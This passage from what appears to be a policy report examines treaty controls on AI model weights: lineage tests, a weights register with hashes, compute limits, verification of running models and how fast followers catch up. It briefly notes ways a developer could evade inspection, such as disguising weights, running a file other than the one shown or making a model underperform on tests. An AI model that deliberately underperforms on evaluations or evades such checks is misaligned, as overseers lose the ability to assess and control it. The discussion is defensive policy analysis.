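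Zhu and colleagues concede that they can't list every way of disguising weights, so someone may find one that defeats their tests. The tests also count a distilled student as independent of its teacher, because the student was trained from its own starting weights.

### From pairs to family trees

A positive result means that two models' weights have a common origin. It doesn't establish whether the models are parent and child or two children of the same parent. Zhu and colleagues leave reconstructing complete family trees to future work.

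Distances between weights could help establish descent. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model, P, into models A and B. If both change the weights by the same amount but in unrelated directions, A and B will be about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from P, by Pythagoras' theorem. An inspector who links each model to its nearest relative would then correctly place P between A and B.

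But the distances would be the same if A were the original, P its child and B its grandchild. The inspector would need release dates or training records to tell which came first, and release dates can mislead because a developer can release an older model last. If a model's units had been shuffled, the inspector would have to put them back in order before measuring the distances. A merged model has several parents, so it wouldn't fit into a tree. Even so, if a treaty applies duties to every descendant of a covered model, the inspector often wouldn't need the exact tree. The inspector would need to show that the covered model came first and that the suspect model shares its weights.

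### Tests that need only a model's outputs

Many developers offer access to a model but keep its weights private. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test for descent using only the models' outputs. They give the same short random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and unrelated control models, and count how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's. If the suspect matches one possible parent significantly more often than any control model, they conclude that it descends from that parent.

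Using more prompts can make this test's positive results less reliable. Suppose a suspect agrees with a possible parent on 30% of prompts and with the best control model on 27%. With 300 prompts, chance would produce a lead that large about one time in five. With 3,000 prompts, it would do so about one time in 200, so the lead looks meaningful, but the cause may be that the two models learned from similar web pages. In the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, as the number of prompts grew, the test found more of the true descendants, but its precision (the share of positive results that were correct) fell.

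The choice of control models also matters. Two medical models, for example, will look suspiciously similar if all the controls are general models. With only four controls chosen at random, precision was 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test the method against developers who try to evade it, and their largest models had 4 billion parameters.

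*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the training data and needs no control models. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, and a model memorizes what it saw late in training slightly better than what it saw early. A descendant inherits this pattern, so the original developer can check whether the suspect model predicts the later examples better than the earlier ones. An independent model's predictions should not track that random order, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts.

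The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 would be no larger than the typical chance variation, but with a million it would be ten times as large. The test can also catch honest mistakes. It showed that a popular research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, was almost certainly trained on a different version of its dataset than the one named in its documentation.

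Sometimes an investigator has only text, such as posts from a suspicious account. Kuditipudi and colleagues look for phrases that the text shares with late parts of the training data, or repeat the last stretch of the original model's training on reshuffled data and check whether the text fits the true order best. Retraining needs far less text than phrase matching, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model. In small experiments, it also lost its power to detect descent once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

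| Test | What the tester needs | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing hidden units | weights of both models | 210 pairs | all 69 related pairs found |
| Comparing answers | queries to the suspect, possible parents and controls | 3,000 prompts per model | 90–95% of positives correct, 80–90% of descendants found |
| Training order, with queries | queries and the parent's training order | 100,000 to 5 million tokens | p-value of 10^-8 or less for all but six of 41 fine-tuned models |
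| Training order, shared phrases | text and the parent's training order | 19 million tokens | median p-value of 0.0003 for an unmodified model |
| Training order, with retraining | text, the parent's training data and chips | 640 tokens | median p-value of 0.001 for an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model |

A dishonest accuser could fake the evidence for either kind of training-order test by querying a rival's model, sorting the training examples by how well that model predicts them, and presenting the result as the original order. To prevent this, a treaty could require developers to deposit a hash of the training order when they declare a model. Both kinds of test also require the accuser to reveal some training data to whoever checks the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

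### How rare errors become many accusations

Suppose a treaty body tests 10,000 models for hidden descent from one covered model, and 20 of them do descend from it. If the test detects 18 of those 20 but also flags 1% of the unrelated models, the body will wrongly accuse the developers of about 100 models, and only about 15% of its accusations will be correct.

| False-positive rate | False accusations | True descendants found | Share of accusations that are correct |
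|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| 0.0005% | 0.05 | 18 | 99.7% |

Screening against 50 covered models at the 1% rate would produce around 5,000 false matches. The precision that Nikolić and colleagues report would also fall, because 383 of the 531 models in their larger collection were true derivatives, and a treaty body would encounter a much smaller share.

The weight tests of Zhu and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because related models give p-values so small that the body can set a very strict threshold without missing them. The main risk is then ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong label that pythia-2.8b-deduped apparently had. If one file in 10,000 is mislabelled, the body could accuse the wrong developer even when the p-value is 10^-300.

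Accusers can also choose among many fingerprinting methods, and researchers keep developing more. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), for example, proposes a new one. An accuser who ran 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would have an 18% chance of at least one false match and could publish only that result. Treaty members should therefore agree on the tests and thresholds before any dispute begins.

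### What a treaty body could establish, and who should prove it

A treaty body could usually establish whether two models share an origin if it had the weights of both on a secured machine that releases only the result. With query access and a deposited training order, it could often reach nearly the same confidence about a fine-tuned model, unless the suspect model's developer had retrained it so roughly that its quality suffered. The three weakest results in the experiments came from models damaged in this way. Evidence from query access alone would justify further investigation but not a penalty. With neither weights nor queries, the body would depend on large amounts of text or on people, such as whistleblowers and engineers interviewed by inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes these sources as relatively simple to set up but of uncertain effectiveness.

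The accuser should first have to present either a positive result on an agreed test or specific evidence from inside the accused company. Otherwise a company could force a rival to open its data centre by anonymously posting a correlation between their models on GitHub. Once the accuser has met this requirement, the accused developer would have to give inspectors the weights for a full comparison. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, and the comparison would do it little harm if it is innocent.

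If a member state refuses to cooperate, other members could presume that the model is a descendant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear non-proliferation practice allows a similar presumption against an uncooperative state, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. A developer that says it trained its model from scratch could support that claim with the random starting weights and versions saved during training. Inspectors could rerun a few short stretches of training to see whether they lead from one saved version to the next, although methods for detecting faked records still need work.

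The body could have begun testing Pangu without Huawei's permission, because Huawei and Alibaba had both published their models' weights. A positive result would have made Pangu a descendant of Qwen under the treaty, whatever Huawei had written in its documentation. It wouldn't have proved that Huawei's managers lied, since an engineer could have started from a mislabelled file. Duties to guard or assess a model can follow from descent alone, but a penalty for concealing descent should require evidence that the developer knew about it.

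## Declaring weights, copies and storage sites under a treaty

Lineage tests compare models that inspectors already know about. To learn of other models, a treaty body would depend largely on what states and developers declare. Two related draft treaties have detailed rules requiring states to declare chips and large training runs, but neither has an article on stored weights. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a fuller version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the same danger.

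### What the two drafts limit

Both drafts define a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so the drafts treat unauthorised training above their limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

A "training run" is any computation that optimises a model's parameters with gradient-based or other learning methods. The definition lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside pre-training, so a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its work an update. The limits are the same in both drafts:

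- no training run above 10^24 operations
- no post-training run, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23
- advance reporting of runs above 10^22, with access to code and data for inspectors and saved versions of the model on request.

Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so the tighter limit applies. At the chip speed and price used in the earlier examples, a run reaches the reporting level when it costs about $14,000 and the post-training ban when it costs about $140,000.

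The drafts differ in who approves a reported training run. Under the book's draft, an international agency has 30 days to respond or ask for more time, and its silence counts as approval. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an agreed list.

The table applies the limits to cases from earlier sections and a few acts that involve no training.

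| Act | Operations | Result under both drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a model like Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | banned |
| One million-dollar run to make an open model more dangerous | about 7 × 10^23 | banned |
| Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 2.5 × 10^21 | no report |
| The 200-dollar fine-tuning of Llama 2 | about 1.4 × 10^20 | no report |
| Copying, publishing or averaging weights | no training | no specific rule |

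The limits therefore cover distillation only by counting the compute used to train the student, which is often small. The book's draft would also restrict research into better ways of generating training data, and that could cover new distillation methods. Both drafts forbid publishing banned research, but neither has a similar rule against publishing weights. The limits apply to each run separately. A developer could apparently train an old model further in two runs of 9 × 10^22 operations each and stay under the ban's threshold both times, though it would have to report both.

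### Why the drafts regulate training and chips

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations in mid-2025, many of them with published weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using those models, but feasible to stop large modifications.

They would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training. The number of operations used in training is easier to measure, and large runs need thousands of expensive chips that inspectors can count. They also think checking that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous.

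This approach works only if the treaty comes early enough. Scher and colleagues say that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments will need to control its use as well as further training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't obviously pose that problem. If that has changed by the time states sign, a treaty that limits only training would leave the most dangerous weights with whoever already holds them.

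Scher and colleagues' rules on chips restrict the use of large models indirectly. Any cluster with more computing power or accelerator memory than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared, monitored facility. But qtum's compressed version of Kimi K3 runs on eight H100s, half the permitted number. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might later fall to eight, but a rule for clusters larger than eight would still not cover that machine.

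Most other proposals also start from training compute, but their thresholds differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10^21 operations, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10^25, in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals use properties of the model itself. PauseAI's threshold also includes parameter counts and expected capabilities, and the researchers Alaga and Schuett would let tests for dangerous capabilities decide whether a developer may continue. Scholefield and colleagues want a network of national safety institutes to audit models and information security above a compute threshold, with the power to pause development. Such an audit can establish that a model is dangerous or poorly guarded, but the institutes would also need to know where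 copies of the model's file are to control it afterwards.

### A register for weights

The chip rules in the two drafts are a useful pattern for declaring weights. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of its large clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

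Weights need some different fields, because a chip has one location and a serial number, whereas a model can be in forty places and has no number until somebody assigns one. An entry for a covered closed model could look like this:

| Field | What the holder declares | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a serial number and file fingerprints | all members |
| Parents | every model whose weights or mass-collected outputs went into this one | all members |
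| Compute | operations added, and the total including the parents' | all members |
| Assessment | tests performed, their dates and results | members see a summary |
| Custodian | the company or agency that must guard the weights | all members |
| Copies | the number permitted and the number held, including backups, and who has the keys | members see the numbers |
| Storage sites | buildings and machines | inspectors, when they need it |
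| Transfers | sender, recipient, date and fingerprint on arrival | inspectors and the states involved |

Members would see the entries but would not get access to the models themselves. Both drafts likewise deny states access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. The assessment field should record what testers tried, and never just the word "safe". Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current evaluations can't certify a system's safety.

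An exact copy needs only a new line in the existing entry. A quantised copy is recorded the same way, but with its own fingerprint. A model made by further training, merging or pruning should get a new entry that names its parents. Developers save versions constantly during training, so the duty to declare a version could begin when a holder deploys it, gives it to somebody else or keeps it for more than 30 days. Versions kept for a shorter time would still need the same protection, and the developer could declare them together as one series. A laboratory that distils its own covered model would list that model as a parent of the new one.

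The copy and site fields serve no purpose for a published model. One entry with the publication date, the developer and the assessment would be enough. China's interim registration of technology exports already collects some of this information, but it doesn't cover copies that stay in the country.

### What a fingerprint proves

The fingerprint in each entry is a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A program that reads 2 gigabytes a second would take about 13 minutes to fingerprint Kimi K3's published weights.

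Inspectors can use a hash of the weights to confirm that a declared file is the one assessors tested, or that a customer received what the developer declared. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, so a state can deposit it without disclosing them. If the model leaks, hosting sites can use the hash to block exact copies.

A matching hash is strong evidence that two files are identical, but changing even one weight changes the hash, so inspectors still need lineage tests to identify derivatives. Hashes can't find undeclared copies either, because inspectors must have a file before they can compute its hash. Even then, the holder can prevent a match by altering one weight, saving the file in another format or encrypting it, so inspectors can infer little about a file's origin from a mismatch.

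Encryption also causes problems for honest holders, because an encrypted backup has a different hash from the weights inside it. The register should record both hashes, and inspectors could occasionally watch a custodian decrypt a backup and check that the result matches the recorded hash.

### One entry from declaration to deletion

Suppose a company in Montreal has a closed model called Heron, which has a trillion parameters and was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. In March the company declares a working copy in Montreal and an encrypted backup in Calgary. The treaty body permits four copies.

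In May the company licenses Heron to a bank in Singapore. It gives 14 days' notice, the same as for chips, although sending the 2 terabytes takes only 27 minutes on a fast link. When the weights arrive, the bank computes their fingerprint, and inspectors compare it with the entry.

In July the bank fine-tunes its copy on 5 billion tokens of financial records. By the 6PD approximation, this takes 3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.01% of Heron's training. Both draft treaties would require a report, since the run exceeds 10^22 operations, but neither would ban it. The result, Heron-S, gets its own entry with Heron listed as its parent, and the bank must guard both files equally well. A quick test shows whether the fine-tuning weakened the safeguards.

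In October the bank deletes its copy of the original. An inspector watches, checks the declared backups and issues a certificate.

| | March | May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared copies of Heron | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Declared copies of Heron-S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sites with either model | Montreal, Calgary | Montreal, Calgary, Singapore | Montreal, Calgary, Singapore | Montreal, Calgary, Singapore |

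The deletion reduces the number of copies but hardly changes the risk in Singapore, because Heron-S keeps nearly all of Heron's abilities. If the bank made Heron-S with an adapter and kept the adapter, it could also recover Heron from Heron-S. The certificate should therefore cover only the deleted copy, and the site's duties should continue until no descendant with those abilities remains there. For the same reason, Heron's entry should stay open after its last declared copy is gone.

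### Checking which model is running

A fingerprint identifies a file on a disk, but a dishonest operator could show inspectors one file and run another. Scher and Thiergart discuss running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The chip could then confirm that the weights in use are the ones assessors tested. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

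*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, covers two further methods. Inspectors could attach devices that record the data passing between chips, then check the recordings against the declared work. They could also repeat part of that work on a small cluster that both sides have secured. The paper warns that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

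An inspector can check for undeclared models by rerunning a small random sample of an operator's answers on the declared weights. If the operator secretly uses an undeclared model for 1% of its answers, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it does so for only 0.1% of answers, the chance falls to 39%. The method assumes that the same model gives the same answer twice, which requires careful control because small differences in how chips order their arithmetic can change a word.

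The operator might also leave some work out of its records. Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for the chips' time until too little remains unexplained for a violation. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain 95% of them, the remaining 36,000 provide about 5 × 10^22 operations. At that rate, a hidden run of 10^24 operations would take over a year and a half, but the operator could secretly do a reportable fine-tuning run every month. The 200-dollar fine-tuning of Llama 2 would need about 100 chip-hours, and a compressed K3 running all month would need 5,760. Accounting for chip time can therefore rule out a large training run, but not a small modification or the use of an undeclared model.

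### Copies nobody declared

Both studies are about finding hidden computing rather than hidden files. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can train a model together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

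A stored model needs no accelerators, and 2 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose a hidden drive than a secret data centre. The RAND working paper notes that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A data centre needs builders, suppliers and engineers, but one trusted employee could hide a drive.

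Surprise inspections would need changes to work for weights. Under both drafts, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. These rules suit racks of chips, but an operator could send K3's weights out over a fast link in 21 minutes and wipe the disks. Inspectors would need the right to monitor or cut the site's network connections as soon as they announced the inspection, though the operator could still wipe the disks.

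A register can't prove that no undeclared copies exist, but it would make them easier to act on when found. If inspectors found Heron's weights in an unlisted building in Halifax, they could establish a breach without first proving who had moved the file or whether anyone had permission. A company would also find it hard to sell a service based on an undeclared model or run it in a monitored data centre. These obstacles wouldn't deter a government that kept one copy in a safe in case the treaty collapsed. Members should assume that such copies may exist and rely on the limits on chips to make large-scale use slow and visible.

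### Secrecy and the risk of theft

Governments will resist declaring military models and where they keep them, but they have accepted something similar for nuclear weapons. As Scher and colleagues point out, START I included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for strategic arms. Scher and colleagues also sketch six stages by which an AI agreement might develop. In the second, the United States and China exchange annual confidential disclosures about their most consequential systems, including purposes, capabilities and data centre locations, but excluding weights and algorithms.

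A list of storage sites would also help thieves. Foreign intelligence services probably know the largest data centres already, so the list would mainly expose backup sites and smaller customers. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would have to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so each would learn where the other stores its models. The book's draft, by contrast, lets the agency share information about declared training runs only if it finds a violation.

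Both drafts create a more serious risk by requiring developers to hand over saved versions of a model on request. The technical body could end up holding many countries' models, which would be worth far more to a thief than a list of addresses. Inspectors could usually test models at the developer's site instead, and both drafts already allow evaluations in monitored data centres.

States could commit to a list of sites while keeping the addresses secret. For each site, the state would hash the address together with a long random number and deposit only the hash. The random number would prevent a spy from hashing the address of every known data centre and looking for matches. When inspectors chose an entry to check, the state would reveal its address and number, and the hash would prove that the entry hadn't changed since the deposit. If inspectors found covered weights somewhere, they could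 demand the entry for that site, and a state that couldn't produce one would be in breach. The deposit would still reveal the number of sites unless the state added a few blank entries.

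## How long a control on weights lasts: the speed at which others catch up

A state that never obtains a covered model's weights can still train an equally capable model of its own. Doing so takes less computation every year as researchers find better methods and data, so a control on particular weights loses value even if nobody leaks or steals them or distils the model. How fast it loses value depends on how quickly the computation needed for a given ability falls. Published estimates range from a factor of about 3 a year to a factor of about 60.

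### Three estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the lowest estimate, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as it gets more parameters and data, and in which each parameter and piece of data could count for more every year. The best-fitting yearly increase implies that the computation needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. Their 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly factor of between 5.3 and 1.8.

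Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training computation and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each family in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, which rests on only 12 models. The first two Llama families imply gains of 5 and 4 times a year and the third implies 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

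MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It takes a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, fits a line through the models that reached it with successively less training compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold on an average that gives more weight to the better-documented scores. The author warns that this quick analysis might contain major mistakes, and expects the true figure to be about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

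### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and the prediction of text, not post-training, which has since produced models that reason at length before answering. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues uses benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, but excludes distilled models. MIRI's researcher includes them, arguing that a developer who catches up by distilling has still caught up. Including them seems right for a treaty, since its members need to know how soon somebody can match a controlled model by any available means.

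The method probably overstates the speed, though. It selects the lowest computation figure at each level, so any error that understates a model's computation can set the trend. Critics who replied to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that developers may train newer models with benchmarks in mind, and that reasoning models shift some computation from training to use. One of these critics still forecast a thirteenfold fall in the computation needed to reach one level over the following year.

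Comparing just two models can give a misleading estimate of how quickly the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4 on Epoch's index of capabilities and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 and took 5.8 × 10^24. These figures imply an 86-fold fall in under seven months, but Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, both scores have margins of error several points wide, and xAI may have used far more computation than it needed.

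Progress may not happen at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer design that current language models use. It also finds much smaller gains in small models than in large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of the improvement, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

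### From 10^26 operations to 10^25

If the computation needed for an ability falls by a factor r each year, a model that took F₀ operations can be matched with F₁ after

t = log(F₀ / F₁) / log r

years. The table starts from a model that took 10^26 operations.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Until 10^25 is enough | Until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
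| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

At the chip speed and price used in the earlier examples, 10^26 operations cost about 140 million dollars, 10^25 cost 14 million and 10^24 cost 1.4 million. Each tenfold fall lets many more organisations afford the training. The last column also matters for the two draft treaties that ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers could lawfully match a 10^26-operation model under that ceiling after one to four years, unless the drafts' restrictions on research slowed them down.

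The formula assumes that the follower's budget stays the same. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year and the follower also doubles its computation each year, the combined factor is 6, and the time needed to close a tenfold gap falls from 2.1 years to 1.3. A follower that already has as many chips as the leader needs only the leader's methods to catch up.

### How far behind followers have been

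Measured lags avoid these assumptions, because they reflect the chips, methods and distilled data that followers actually had. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better. The lag, meaning the time since that date, averaged four months, compared with three between January 2023 and October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher.

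Open models may be more than six months behind. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier depended heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) judged it about eight months behind, similar to GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it looked about two months behind. DeepSeek's own technical paper gives a lag of 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI later found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it.

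For cyberattacks alone, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from October 2026, of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities. The two organisations use different tests, so the newer figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it gives no sign that the gap is still closing.

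| Measurement | Followers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open models, many subjects | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, many subjects | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, many subjects | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
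| Epoch AI, August 2025 | models that fit on a consumer graphics card | a year or less |

Inspectors have no data centre to watch once an equally capable model fits on a consumer graphics card in somebody's home.

All these lags start at the leading model's release. The developer may have had the finished weights for months before then, and a thief who took them during that time would have gained a longer lead than the table shows.

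### Whether a short lag makes controls pointless

Guarding weights can be worthwhile even if others catch up within six months. The lags in the table arose while the leading companies kept their best weights private. If somebody had posted GPT-5.5's weights on the day OpenAI released the model, anyone could have had the same abilities that day. A developer that guards each new model in turn can keep outsiders several months behind for as long as it continues, even though each set of weights soon loses its importance.

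The value of those months depends on what defenders can do with them. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly 1,000 dollars each, before users received the fixes. Several months' warning might be enough to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. It would help much less against a new pathogen if, as Amodei fears, building defences takes years.

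An average lag can also hide a large gap in a particular ability. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software. K3 never gained the power to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. A control on weights does the most good when only a few models have a dangerous ability. UK AISI cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps in ability.

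How long the control is useful also depends on who catches up. If the first to do so is a laboratory in another member state, and it guards its weights equally well, criminals still can't get the ability. The control loses its purpose once a developer outside the treaty, or one that publishes its weights, catches up. A rule on existing weights can't postpone that alone, but a treaty could do so by also limiting training and assessing models before release.

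### Fixed, falling and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to understand and lets developers plan ahead. It would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, although the two have similar scores. As methods improve, more models of the same ability would fall below it. As budgets grow, it would also cover more models that are no longer exceptional.

Members could instead lower the threshold each year in step with gains in efficiency, but the rate is difficult to choose. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would stand at 1.1 × 10^25 if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, and at 2.8 × 10^22 if it fell by a factor of 60. That much computation costs about $15 million at the higher threshold and $39,000 at the lower one. The higher threshold might miss dangerous models. The lower one would cover university projects and company chatbots, and inspectors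 could not detect most of the training runs it covered.

A relative threshold covers a model according to how it compares with others. The floating exclusion in 4E091 and the top-ten test in the Chinese draft both work this way. Nobody has to predict the rate of progress, and the list stays short. But the tenth-best model may be harmless, or the twentieth may be dangerous. Members would also argue about which tests to use, as the two-month and eight-month figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest. A developer could also make its model do badly on the tests to avoid the duties.

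| Threshold | What members must know | Main error over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | training computation | misses efficient models, keeps unexceptional ones |
| Falling | training computation and the rate of progress | far too high or too low if the rate is wrong |
| Relative | every leading model's results on agreed tests | ignores how dangerous a model is |

A combination would work better than any of these alone. A falling compute threshold could decide which developers must report a model, and tests for dangerous abilities could decide which models they must guard. The threshold could fall threefold each year by default, which is close to the lowest of the three estimates. Members could vote for a faster or slower change based on which recent models had shown dangerous abilities with the least training compute. Without a default, a single member could keep an outdated threshold by refusing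 to agree to a new one. The threshold would also need a floor, because inspectors could not realistically find training runs below a certain size.

### Taking models off the list

Suppose a treaty adds 30 closed models a year to its list and never removes any, and published models catch up with each one after six months. After five years the list has 150 models, but only about 15 are still ahead of what anyone can download. Inspectors would spend most of their time on the other 135, and the owners of those models would pay for high security even though anyone could download a model about as capable.

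A model's age alone is a poor reason to stop controlling its weights. GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind the frontier in cyber capabilities but could still produce working attacks on Firefox. The decision should depend on whether a published model already has the same dangerous abilities.

A model's average score doesn't show how capable it is in each field. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. An old closed model could fall behind open ones overall and still be the best available at planning work with viruses. The treaty body would therefore have to compare the models in each dangerous field before it lifted the duty to guard the weights.

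Removal can also be partial. The body could first lower the required security, for example from RAND's SL4 to SL2, and end the inspections later. It should keep the model's fingerprint and its place in the lineage records, since some descendants may have dangerous abilities that the original lacks. Removal shouldn't be automatic when a stronger open model appears, as it was under 4E091. The owner might publish the weights the next day, and if the comparison between the two models later proved wrong, putting the model back on the list would not recover the copies.
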